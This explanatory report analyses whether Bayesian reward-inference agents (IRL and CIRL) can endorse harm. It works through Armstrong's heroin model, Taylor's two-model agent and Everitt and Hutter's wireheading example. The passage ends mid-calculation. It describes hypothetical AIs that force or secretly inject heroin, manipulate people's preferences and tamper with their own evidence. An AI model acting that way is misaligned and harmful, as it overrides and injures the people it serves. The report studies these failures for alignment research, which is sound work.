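# Whether Bayesian reward inference from human behaviour can endorse harmful actions

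## How an AI infers what a person wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. In IRL, the machine observes another agent's behaviour and infers the reward function from it. Economists do something similar when they infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases.

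Inferring a reward function from behaviour is attractive because people are bad at writing reward functions themselves. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot, rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. An AI that learned the reward function from its owner might avoid this. But Stuart Armstrong argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) that such an AI could end up manipulating its owner, and two other AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, disputed this in the comments. Their disagreement depends on details of how the inference works.

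Most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) describes the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. The learner sees some or all of a policy and has to recover the reward function behind it.

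Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, one that gives zero to everything makes every action optimal, so it fits any record of behaviour. The learner also needs an assumption about how a person with a given reward function would act. This report calls that assumption the human model, though this literature calls it a behavioural model or expert model. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how much these difficulties matter depends on what the reward function is used for. A wrong reward function is good enough for imitating a skilled driver if it yields good driving. But the reward function itself has to be right if the aim is to find out what a person wants and then act on it, which is the use in dispute.

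### The game with two players

In the original form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner observes the person without interacting with them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using IRL directly to align an AI with a person. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would try to get coffee for itself in the morning instead of for its owner. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, but someone training a robot will slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

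Their remedy was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of world states;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the AI;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one;
- a reward function R(state, human action, AI action; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
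- a prior, known to both players, over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor.

The starting state and θ are drawn from the prior, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The AI sees only states and actions, never its reward. Because the two share a reward, the human benefits from teaching and the AI benefits from learning, though neither aim is written into the game.

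The setup assumes that θ is fixed, so the AI's actions can change its beliefs about θ but not θ itself.

Games in which cooperating players hold private information are generally very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a CIRL game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who knows only what both players know. Each turn, the coordinator gives the AI one action and gives the human a list with one action for every possible θ. The human, who knows the true θ, takes the action listed for it. The coordinator's problem has no more hidden states than the number of world states times the number of possible θs, and every pair of strategies in the game has an equivalent coordinator strategy with the same total reward.

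It follows that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the AI's moves depend only on the current state and its posterior, meaning its probabilities over θ after it has taken the evidence into account. The human's moves depend on these and on θ itself. The AI can therefore forget the rest of the history. So if an AI of this kind does something terrible, the explanation has to lie in its posterior, in how it reached that posterior, or in the reward functions it considered.

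The game is still hard after the reduction, because the number of possible lists of instructions for the coordinator grows exponentially with Θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant, and their method also works for humans who are less than rational. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work still used only around ten reward parameters or fewer, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10^400 reward parameters.

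A more awkward limit is that the reduction finds the best that two players could do if both were rational and had agreed on their strategies beforehand, as Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) observe in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. Real people satisfy neither condition. This also affects the inference because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses, the AI's change of belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it saw. An action is evidence only by comparison with what the person would have done had they wanted something else, so the AI needs some basis for that comparison.

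### Bayes' rule and its two inputs

It gets it from the human model. Write D for the observed behaviour and R for a candidate reward function. Bayes' rule for rewards, in the form that appears in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), is

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

The prior is how probable the AI thought a reward function R was before it saw any behaviour. The likelihood is how probable the observed behaviour would be if R were the person's reward function, and it comes from the human model. The AI multiplies the two for every candidate R and rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the human model as replaceable, so using a different one changes the likelihood but not the method. The calculation includes no test of whether the human model is accurate.

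Three human models will come up again and again.

The simplest model of the person's behaviour assumes that they always choose an action with the highest Q-value. If they do anything that would be suboptimal under a reward function R, the likelihood of R becomes zero and stays zero regardless of later evidence, so a single accidental action can rule out the person's true reward function.

A less strict model allows a fixed rate of error. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each optimal action one probability and each of the others a smaller one. If the smaller probability is zero, this is the optimal model again. If the two probabilities are equal, the person is choosing at random and the AI learns nothing. Taylor used a human of this kind, right 80 per cent of the time, in her reply to Armstrong. The model ignores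 the size of a mistake, so the person is as likely to make a fatal mistake as a trivial one, such as picking the slower of two queues.

The Boltzmann model corrects that by making better actions exponentially more likely:

P(action a in state s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q(s, b)) over all available actions b

The number β measures how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues explain that a very large β describes a perfect optimiser, and a β near zero describes someone indifferent to the consequences. This model is widely used in the field, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on it. Skalse and Abate list it as one of three standard models, along with full optimality and maximal causal entropy, a close relative in which the person also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. They do not list the fixed error rate.

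*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites several studies in which the Boltzmann model predicted human actions and supported accurate learning. Skalse and Abate are much more critical of the model. They describe the usual models as forms of noisy optimality and cite observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions. The two assessments are compatible, because a model can predict well where people know what they are doing and make occasional mistakes, yet fail to account for someone whose choices go wrong in the same direction every time. Heroin is a good test case partly because all three models assume mistakes are random, and an addicted person's choices are not much like random mistakes.

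### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate CIRL with a game small enough to solve by hand. A human and an AI make office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The AI then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The AI starts with a uniform prior, so it considers every θ equally probable.

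In the published illustration, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, the human makes one of each whenever θ is in the middle third. An expert demonstrator would instead maximise the reward of their own turn as though no AI were there. Two paperclips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is always worth 1, so the expert makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5.

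Suppose the AI sees two paperclips. Every θ below 0.5 now has likelihood zero and every θ above it has likelihood one, so the posterior is uniform between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in this last phase, when the AI acts alone and will learn nothing more, its best policy is to act as if θ equalled the posterior mean. The AI therefore makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 67.5 in expectation at 0.75, compared with 50 for fifty of each (whatever θ is) and 22.5 for 90 staples.

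Suppose that θ was really 0.51. The human barely prefers paperclips, and the 90 paperclips give them a reward of 45.9 when they could have had a reward of 50. The AI still chose correctly given its evidence. Paperclips are the worse choice only when θ is below 5/9, which has a posterior probability of one in nine, and perfect knowledge of θ would raise the expected reward only from 67.5 to about 67.8. This is an ordinary error of inference, which an agent will sometimes make if it has to act before it is certain.

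The same two paperclips mean different things under different human models. With the uniform prior unchanged, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Human model | Mean θ after two paperclips | Expected worth of 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | 0.75 | 67.5 |
| Optimal 80% of the time, each other choice 10% | 0.69 | 62.5 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.65 | 58 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 45 |

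In the bottom row the AI has learnt nothing and makes 50 of each. Every row has the same evidence and the same prior.

A human who understands how the AI interprets their actions can do better than the expert. At θ = 0.51, they could make one of each, losing 0.02 on their own turn, and the AI would then make 50 of each, a gain of 4.1. This choice gives a higher total as long as 1 + 50 exceeds 2θ + 90θ, which means θ must be below 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, the lower limit is 41/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report an equilibrium with these limits, and with such a teacher the AI's mistake almost disappears. This requires the AI to know that it is dealing with a teacher. An AI that expects an expert but meets a teacher has the wrong human model, although in this game the error happens to do no harm.

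Fisac and colleagues tested how much an AI gains from interpreting a person's actions correctly, using a simulated kitchen where it had to help cook one of four recipes without being told which. When the cook chose actions by considering what the AI would infer from them, and the AI interpreted them accordingly, the pair made the right meal 97 per cent of the time. When the cook ignored the AI's inferences and the AI used standard IRL, they made the right meal 46 per cent of the time. The cook in both cases was a Boltzmann model with β = 5, so the comparison shows how much a correct human model can help but provides little evidence about whether real cooks behave like this one.

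### What "endorse" and "Bayesian" mean

An AI endorses a harmful action, in the sense used here, if the action has the highest expected reward under the AI's posterior and is bad for the person, as measured by what the person really wants. The AI doesn't need to approve of the action or have any attitude towards it. An AI that forces a drug on someone because of a bug, or because it misjudged the dose, has not endorsed the harm.

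The paperclip example at θ = 0.51 shows a related but milder problem. The AI picked the option it rated highest when the human would have rated another one higher, but the 45.9-unit outcome was disappointing and hardly harmful. More evidence about θ would also have helped. In Armstrong's example, set out in *Heroin model*, more evidence about the person instead leads the AI to switch from leaving them alone to forcing heroin on them, which is why the example attracted so much argument.

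The disputants did not always use "Bayesian" in the same way. Here a method is Bayesian if it has a prior over reward functions, a likelihood that gives the probability of behaviour under each reward function, and a posterior over which it averages when choosing what to do. Plenty of working methods lack at least one of these. Melo and Lopes report that the sampling needed to approximate a posterior takes a lot of computation, and that several later methods therefore looked only for the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Such a method has a likelihood but no prior and no averaging. Given the expert's two paperclips, it would score every θ above 0.5 equally and need another rule to choose among them. A program that accepts whatever people say about their preferences has no likelihood.

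The definition allows a Bayesian agent to have a very inaccurate model of humans. Christiano held that taking human statements at face value amounts to giving up on the Bayesian approach as people usually imagine it. Armstrong replied that an AI can assume that humans are perfectly rational, fit a reward function to their behaviour on that assumption, and still be perfectly Bayesian. Under the definition used here, Armstrong is right that such an AI counts as Bayesian, provided it uses the assumption as a likelihood to update a prior. Much of what follows concerns the separate question of whether an agent can use an inaccurate model consistently, both to interpret a person's behaviour and to predict it.

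Armstrong says that an AI that has a prior and a likelihood and applies Bayes' rule correctly can still endorse a harmful action, and that learning more about how people behave can lead it to do so. Christiano says he cannot construct a Bayesian agent that manipulates people in this way unless its designers dictate the update rule directly or let the person's preferences depend on what the AI does. Taylor says the example, as she reconstructs it, needs an AI that predicts people with one model and infers their wishes with another that contradicts it, a design she had never seen anyone advocate.

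## The case that knowing more can lead a Bayesian agent to force harm on someone

A conversation with Taylor convinced Armstrong that people were not understanding his argument, so he formalized it. In *Heroin model*, an AI makes one decision, and a reader can check every probability by hand. As in CIRL, the AI treats the person's reward function as a fact it cannot change. So if the AI goes wrong, it can't be because its designers let it rewrite what the person wants.

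### The decision before the AI learns about addiction

The AI can force heroin on the person or leave them alone. The person then strongly seeks heroin, seeks it, stays indifferent, avoids it, or strongly avoids it. These responses have negligible value in themselves and matter only as evidence.

Each reward function has two parts, one for the case where the AI forces heroin on the person and one for the case where it doesn't. Each part takes one of five values, from 2 (the person wants heroin a lot) through 0 (they don't care) to −2 (they strongly want to avoid it). This gives 25 reward functions, of which five are simple rewards, such as "mildly averse to heroin", where the two parts are equal. The other 20 are compound rewards, where the person's attitude depends on whether the AI forced heroin on them.

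Write (x, y) for a reward function with attitude x after forcing and y without it. Armstrong's scores then follow a simple rule:

value of forcing heroin = x

value of abstaining = −y

For someone with the reward (2, 2), who loves heroin in either case, forcing scores 2 and abstaining scores −2. For someone with the compound reward (2, −1), forcing also scores 2, but abstaining scores 1 because it spares them something they mildly dislike.

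The AI models people as perfectly rational, so it is certain that a person with (2, −1) will seek heroin strongly if the AI has forced it on them and avoid it mildly otherwise.

Armstrong gives the AI a sensible prior. Simple rewards are more probable than compound ones, and the AI has a vague idea that people think heroin is bad. It puts a probability of 0.45 on "mildly averse", (−1, −1), and 0.45 on "strongly averse", (−2, −2). These contribute

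forcing: 0.45 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−2) = −1.35

abstaining: 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.35

The remaining 10 per cent of the prior can change each figure by at most 0.2. Forcing is therefore worth at most −1.15 and abstaining is worth at least 1.15, so the AI leaves the person alone.

### The decision afterwards

Armstrong then supposes that the AI learns all about humans before it decides, which he calls a "disaster". In the model, the AI correctly discovers that a person desperately seeks more heroin after someone forces it on them, and that a person left alone mildly avoids it.

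If we assume perfect rationality, each fact has a likelihood of either one or zero. The first fact rules out every reward function whose first part is not 2, and the second rules out every one whose second part is not −1, which leaves only (2, −1). Forcing heroin now scores 2 and abstaining scores 1, so the AI forces heroin on the person.

It helps to take the facts one at a time. Suppose the AI had spread the last 10 per cent of its prior evenly over the other 23 reward functions, which gives (2, −1) a prior probability of less than half of one per cent. The expected values are then as follows:

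| What the AI has learnt | Forcing heroin | Abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.34 | 1.34 | Abstain |
| People left alone mildly avoid heroin | −0.95 | 1.00 | Abstain |
| People forced to take heroin desperately seek more | 2.00 | 0.00 | Force |
| Both facts | 2.00 | 1.00 | Force |

All the harm comes from the AI knowing the fact about addicts. The second row shows that not every fact makes this AI behave worse, although Armstrong draws the general lesson that it behaves worse as it gets better at predicting people. Knowing a fact leads the AI to harm the person only where its human model causes it to misinterpret that fact.

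The AI would have expected to benefit from learning how the person behaves in both situations. If its human model were right, this knowledge would reveal the person's reward function exactly, and knowing the reward function does not make an agent's choices worse on average. The AI also uses one joint probability distribution for both prediction and inference, unlike the two-model agent that Taylor had reconstructed from Armstrong's earlier post. After the update, the AI predicts the person perfectly.

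### Why more evidence about behaviour does not help

The AI won't discover that people aren't rational, because nothing it could observe has zero probability under the assumption that they are. The person has five possible responses in each of two situations, which makes 25 patterns of behaviour, and each pattern fits exactly one of the 25 reward functions. Even if addicts fled from heroin while everyone else desperately sought it, the AI would conclude that people have the reward (−2, 2).

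In richer settings too, the AI can always explain odd behaviour with a more complicated reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that even a constant reward would fit the behaviour. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) later proved more generally that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable human model.

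Allowing for random mistakes doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the AI assumes a fixed error rate, with people giving the right response 80 per cent of the time and each of the four wrong ones 5 per cent of the time. Suppose also that everyone shares one reward function and the prior is the one in the table. After the AI has watched one person being forced to take heroin and another going without, forcing is worth −0.58 and abstaining 1.00, so it still abstains, because one addict's craving could be a mistake. After it has watched two people of each kind, forcing is worth 1.13 and abstaining 0.99, so it forces heroin.

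Two cravings were enough to mislead the AI because the model treats mistakes as independent. When the same unlikely mistake happens again, the AI takes this as strong evidence that it wasn't a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that found this weakness in models of noisy rationality, where repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference.

### The same update with a corrected human model

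Armstrong attributes the problem to an incorrect model of the human. In his corrected version, forced heroin overrides whatever the person wanted, so they seek more of it with probability one under all 25 reward functions. Because the fact about addicts is then equally likely under every reward function, learning it doesn't change the AI's probabilities.

The other fact still counts, assuming that a person left alone acts rationally. Their mild avoidance leaves the five reward functions whose second part is −1. Of these, "mildly averse" began with 0.45, and the others share at most 0.10, so "mildly averse" now has a probability of at least 82 per cent. Even if all the rest sat on (2, −1), forcing would be worth

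0.82 × (−1) + 0.18 × 2 ≈ −0.45

against exactly 1 for abstaining. The AI leaves the person alone, however it spread the last 10 per cent of its prior.

This correction has some psychological support. In a chapter on addiction, Holton and Berridge (2014) describe a desire that has become insulated from what normally undermines desires. An addict may recognise that they will lose their family, friends and job if they take the drug again, and still take it. Behaviour like this is poor evidence of what the person wants overall.

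Armstrong says that the AI cannot update its human model by observation. This is true if the AI is certain that people are rational, but he also mentions the alternative of giving it a probability distribution over several human models. With the evenly spread prior, the behaviour the AI observed has a probability of about 0.004 if people are rational and about 0.47 under the corrected model, in which heroin overrides their wishes. The evidence therefore favours the corrected model by more than 100 to one. An AI that gave both models some probability would force heroin on the person only if it had started out more than 99.5 per cent sure that people are rational.

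That could make the disaster much easier to avoid, depending on the AI's prior over rewards. "Rational, with the compound reward (2, −1)" and "overridden by heroin, but mildly averse" predict identical behaviour in both situations, so observing more people never changes their relative odds. If the AI starts by favouring the second by 100 to one, it will still favour it by 100 to one after any number of observations.

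### How good is the heroin branch?

Taylor said the formal model clarified a great deal but objected to its arithmetic. A compound reward has one branch for when the AI forces heroin on the person and another for when it doesn't. The person never chooses between the branches because the AI does, so their behaviour cannot show how good one is compared with the other.

Subtracting 1,000 from everything in the heroin branch of the reward (2, −1) gives a second reward that predicts the same behaviour. An addict still prefers getting heroin to not getting it by the same margin, so they seek it just as desperately, and a person left alone is unaffected. But the AI scores forcing heroin on someone at 2 under the first reward and −998 under the second.

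The ratio between the two rewards' probabilities is the same in the posterior as in the prior. If the AI gives the second version a probability of p and the first 1 − p, forcing is worth 2 − 1,000p and abstaining is worth 1, so the AI abstains if p is above one in a thousand. If 1,000 were added to the heroin branch instead, a small probability would push the AI towards forcing. In general, the AI forces heroin if the average shift under its prior is greater than −1. Armstrong's 25 reward functions include no shifted versions, which amounts to assuming that the shift is zero.

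An older theorem from econometrics supports Taylor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar's work of 2002 and to later research. It concerns people who follow a model of the Boltzmann type. Two reward functions lead to the same choices, in the same environment and with the same discount factor γ, when they differ by

Φ(s) − γ × the expected value of Φ in the next state

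where Φ can be any bounded function of the state. Let Φ be −1,000 in the state where the AI has forced heroin on the person, and zero everywhere else. Every action open to the addict then loses 1,000. The earlier state gains a compensating amount, but the person has no choice to make there, so nothing they do changes. The AI does have a choice there, and its comparison of the branches changes by 1,000. The theorem holds however rich the data is. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a simpler case to make a related point: someone with only one available action gives an observer no information about their reward.

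Armstrong accepted that levels are a problem whenever one compares reward functions, and replied that the AI should first normalise the functions, or put them on a common scale. He suggested that a procedure for comparing separate reward functions might also work for the branches of a compound one. It may, but a normalisation is an extra assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes two, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. An economist who only wants to predict choices in an unchanged environment can use either, because the predictions are the same. But when an AI is deciding which branch the person ends up in, the choice of normalisation can change its decision.

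Armstrong also explained that his numbers came from originally picturing an AI that estimates the size of a reward from how hard the person works for it. Desperate drug-seeking would then indicate that the heroin branch is very rewarding. Taylor asked why it wouldn't indicate that going without heroin has become very unpleasant, and Armstrong conceded that this was a good point. The distinction matters a lot for the result. An addict for whom a dose is worth 0 and going without is worth −2 seeks heroin as desperately as someone for whom a dose is worth 2 and going without is worth 0. But in the first case the heroin branch is worth at most 0, so the AI abstains.

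Taylor proposed her own way to set the level. Suppose some event X happens whenever the AI administers heroin, and the person has some influence over X. A rational person who prefers the heroin branch will try to make X happen, and one who finds that branch 1,000 worse will try to prevent it. If the person does neither, the AI should conclude that the branches are about equally good and that it has no reason to affect X.

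This would help with real people, most of whom don't ask to be injected with heroin, but it helps less with forced or secret injections. A person who struggles against an injection shows that they prefer to avoid it when struggling might succeed. Once the AI can overpower them or inject them in secret, they can no longer influence whether it happens, and a sufficiently elaborate compound reward could assign value to heroin only in those circumstances. The AI needs a prior that makes such rewards improbable, or an assumption that what people try to prevent is also bad for them when they fail to prevent it. Most people would accept that assumption, but it isn't inferred from the behaviour.

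Taylor and Armstrong also disagreed about how to describe the AI's conduct. Armstrong said that, judged by the corrected human model, the AI acts as if it were manipulating people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Taylor thought this suggested an AI that makes people want the speed of light to be above 100 metres per second, which it already is. Armstrong answered that replacing someone's hard-to-satisfy wishes about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin does make them easier to satisfy. Taylor replied that heroin could make someone harder to satisfy, since an addict might demand twice as much as the AI can supply. Armstrong expected the AI to go further and offer an addict heroin for agreeing that their true reward function was whatever the AI proposed. Taylor predicted that a precise version of this argument would fail because of the same unknown constant.

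### Reasonable addicts and second socks

Other commenters doubted that the person in the model is irrational, since avoiding heroin unless one is already addicted seems quite reasonable. One imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own severe withdrawal symptoms. Nobody gains from taking it once, but anyone who has taken it is better off taking more.

This example weakens Armstrong's diagnosis more than his conclusion. The person who takes the withdrawal drug is perfectly rational, so an AI that assumes rationality has the right human model. It can still force the drug on them if it interprets their craving as a sign that the drug branch is good. The mistake is in the overall value the AI assigns to that branch, which is what Taylor had objected to. Correcting the human model is only one way to avoid it.

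Real addiction doesn't closely resemble the withdrawal drug example, though. Holton and Berridge note that people addicted to alcohol or heroin often relapse long after withdrawal is over, and that cocaine's relatively mild withdrawal symptoms don't make it less addictive. Addicts need not enjoy the drug or expect to. One could still defend their rationality by saying that they want the drug for its own sake, since a reward function doesn't have to depend on pleasure. Observing their drug-taking couldn't refute this defence.

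Armstrong answered the doubts about irrationality by arguing that an AI needs prior assumptions about what is irrational, because "heroin replaces what the person wants" and "the person has a compound reward where heroin is concerned" lead to the same predictions. Another comment uses socks as an example. Someone who is given a single sock may start looking for another, even though they weren't looking for socks before. The formal structure is the same as in the heroin case, but here the AI would be right to take the new desire at face value. If it applied the corrected heroin model to socks, it would ignore its best evidence that people want them in pairs. It would therefore be a mistake to have a general rule against compound rewards, or a rule that the AI should ignore any desire it has provoked.

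In a later post, *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*, Armstrong set out the ambiguity with different numbers. An AI can secretly inject someone with heroin or not. After an injection they choose more heroin, and otherwise they choose a massive feast. Heroin gives 1 unit of pleasure and the feast gives one third. But Armstrong also defines enjoyment, which is pleasure that people would commonly judge to be genuine, and here the feast scores one half and heroin scores nothing. A compound reward counts pleasure after an injection and enjoyment otherwise. Three combinations of a reward and a human model fit the person's behaviour exactly:

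| Human model | Reward | Value of injecting | Value of not injecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rational | Compound | 1 | 1/2 |
| Injection compels the person to choose heroin | Compound | 1 | 1/2 |
| Injection compels the person to choose heroin | Enjoyment | 0 | 1/2 |

The AI injects the person in the first two cases and leaves them alone in the third. The middle row shows that the right human model isn't enough, because the AI will still inject someone if it thinks they have the compound reward. The corrected AI in the original example was safe partly because it put 90 per cent of its prior on simple rewards that count heroin as bad.

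Taylor's objection also applies to the figures in the first two rows. Multiplying all the pleasure scores by 0.4 leaves the person's choices unchanged but lowers the value of injecting the person to 0.4, so the AI abstains. Behaviour doesn't determine how many units of pleasure are worth one unit of enjoyment.

Armstrong has therefore shown that a Bayesian agent can endorse forcing heroin on someone while using a single probability model, treating the person's reward function as fixed and predicting their behaviour perfectly, but not that learning more will generally lead such an agent to endorse this. The agent must also either be almost certain of a bad human model or start with a prior that favours the compound reward. In both cases, its prior must not make the heroin branch much worse than the craving suggests.

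Someone has to supply the assumptions that would prevent this. In his 2017 post *AI safety*, Armstrong argued that if humans were clearly defined agents, it would be easy to define and exclude tricking or modifying them. Since they aren't, someone has to work out how far a heroin injection is a valid way to influence a person's preferences. This is especially hard with addicts because, as he observes in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, they may prefer to remain addicts, although the same people might have preferred never to become addicts had they never started. CIRL assumes that people know their true reward function, so it gives no reason to favour either preference.

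He suggests there that the AI use people's preferences about their own preferences and decisions. The AI would start from what a person's behaviour seems to reveal and subtract any biases, but it would count something as a bias only if the person agreed that it was one. To limit manipulation, the AI could use data it cannot influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. A craving that the AI caused afterwards would then not affect its estimate. But behaviour reveals only some of these higher-order preferences, so the AI might also need to consider what the person would have said if asked. Armstrong acknowledges that the AI could influence the answer by choosing which questions to ask.

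## The case that a consistent Bayesian agent has no motive to manipulate

Before he wrote down the heroin model, Armstrong had argued more broadly in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that any agent whose goal depends on what it learns, including a CIRL agent, has an incentive to manipulate the learning. If an AI scores well by satisfying whatever reward function it ends up inferring, it seems to have a reason to infer one that is easy to satisfy.

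Christiano (paulfchristiano) asked whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation of CIRL that would do this, and said that someone would have to go out of their way to write one. Taylor (jessicata) gave a numerical example and later a set of formulas. Their defence relies on an elementary theorem of probability.

### Why an agent can't expect to move its own beliefs

The theorem is called conservation of expected evidence. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis H the probability P(H) and is about to find out whether E is true. Then

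P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The left side is the agent's present belief. The right side is the average of the two beliefs it might hold afterwards, weighted by how probable the agent considers each. LessWrong's *Conservation of expected evidence* derives this in one step, because both sides are the total probability of H and the right side splits it into the part where E is true and the part where it isn't. The AI Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence for H must be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence against it.

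The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk in it, but seeing milk should. Tampering with the evidence is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. If you know about the picture, seeing milk gives you no evidence about what is in the fridge.

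Christiano called a learning process unbiased when the agent's beliefs are a martingale whatever actions it takes, meaning that its expected future beliefs always equal its present ones. He said that, for an agent with a causal model of the person, this only requires that the AI's actions don't affect the person's values. CIRL meets this requirement by definition, because θ is drawn before anyone moves.

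A consistent Bayesian agent can choose which evidence to collect, but it expects each choice to leave its beliefs unchanged on average. So it can't plan to become convinced that people want something easy.

### Taylor's example

Taylor applied this to an example in which an AI can give a person heroin. The AI thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the person likes heroin. A dose is worth 5 to them if they do and −5 if they don't, and going without is worth 0 either way. The AI either gives them heroin or doesn't, and then the person says whether they like it. In the AI's human model, people report their taste correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they have been given heroin.

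Giving heroin is worth

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

so the AI abstains. Could it do better by counting on what the person will say afterwards? By its own human model, the chance of hearing "I like heroin" after a dose is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

If it hears this, the probability that the person likes heroin rises to 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.73. If it hears the opposite, which it expects 56 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.14. The average is

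0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 = 0.40

which is where it started. The value of the dose averages out in the same way. It looks like 2.27 after the favourable report and −3.57 after the unfavourable one, and the weighted average is −1. The AI would also hear an equally informative report if it gave no heroin, so it has no reason to give any.

Taylor pointed out that the AI's prediction is wrong. It expects that a drugged person will probably still say they dislike heroin, but a real addict might well say the opposite. The AI leaves the person alone partly because it doesn't know what heroin would make them say.

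Christiano argued that the result depends neither on this ignorance nor on the AI having a halfway reasonable model of humans. He imagined an AI that assumes people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says they like death really does, and that could easily cause someone to say so. If the AI learns from the statement, he argued, it must be unaware that its own actions can produce the statement, so it sees no point in producing it. If it is aware, it won't learn from the statement. He could find no case in between where the AI would manipulate anyone.

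### The two-model agent

Taylor then tried to work out what kind of AI Armstrong had in mind. Her reconstruction has two models of the person. P predicts what they will do, and predicts it well. Q is the human model, which the AI uses to infer the reward. Write a for the AI's action, h for the human's response, w for the resulting state of the world and U for a candidate reward function. The AI interprets a response by Bayes' rule using Q:

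Q(U | h, a) = Q(U) × Q(h | U, a) ÷ the sum of the same product over all candidates

But it works out how likely each response is using P:

score(a) = Σ over h of P(h | a) × Σ over w of P(w | h, a) × Σ over U of Q(U | h, a) × U(w)

The two models contradict each other, because averaging Q(h | U, a) over the candidates for U gives a prediction of the response that generally differs from P(h | a). A consistent agent would use the same prediction in both places.

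Taylor put no numbers into these formulas. The calculation that follows is not hers: it takes the 40 per cent, the 80 per cent and the stakes from her first example, and adds the assumption that P correctly predicts that a drugged person is certain to say they like heroin. The AI interprets that report by the 80 per cent rule, which gives 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or 0.73. Because P treats the report as certain, nothing balances it. The dose scores

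0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × (−5) ≈ 2.3

compared with 0 for abstaining. This AI gives heroin.

It helps to put it beside three agents that use one model each:

| Agent | Predicted chance that a drugged person says they like heroin | Belief that they do, after hearing it | Average belief after a dose | Score for giving heroin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, reports 80% reliable | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.40 | −1 |
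| One model, reports always true | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −1 |
| One model, drugged people always say yes | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −1 |
| Two models | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 2.3 |

The second row describes Christiano's credulous AI, and the third describes an AI that fully understands its power over what people say. Both leave the person alone. The two-model agent predicts what the person will say as in the third row, but interprets it as in the first. It performs the steps of Bayes' rule but isn't a consistent Bayesian agent, because it expects to become more convinced that the person likes heroin and never corrects for this in advance.

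A moderate contradiction can also lead the AI to give heroin. If P assigns the report a probability above 11/18, or about 61 per cent, the average belief after a dose passes one half and the AI starts giving the drug. A consistent agent would predict 44 per cent, so a small mismatch does no harm in this example.

Taylor said that this design conflicted with the IRL literature, and Christiano called the use of separate models weird and asked what anyone would gain by it. Everitt and Hutter had published a close relative of it earlier that year, as a warning. Their agent predicts the reward signal it will observe with one distribution, B, and infers the true utility function from the signal with another, C. In their example it plays chess. One candidate utility function gives −1 for losing, the other gives 1 for losing, and both give 0 for a neutral position. The agent correctly considers the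 first twice as probable, so losing is worth

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

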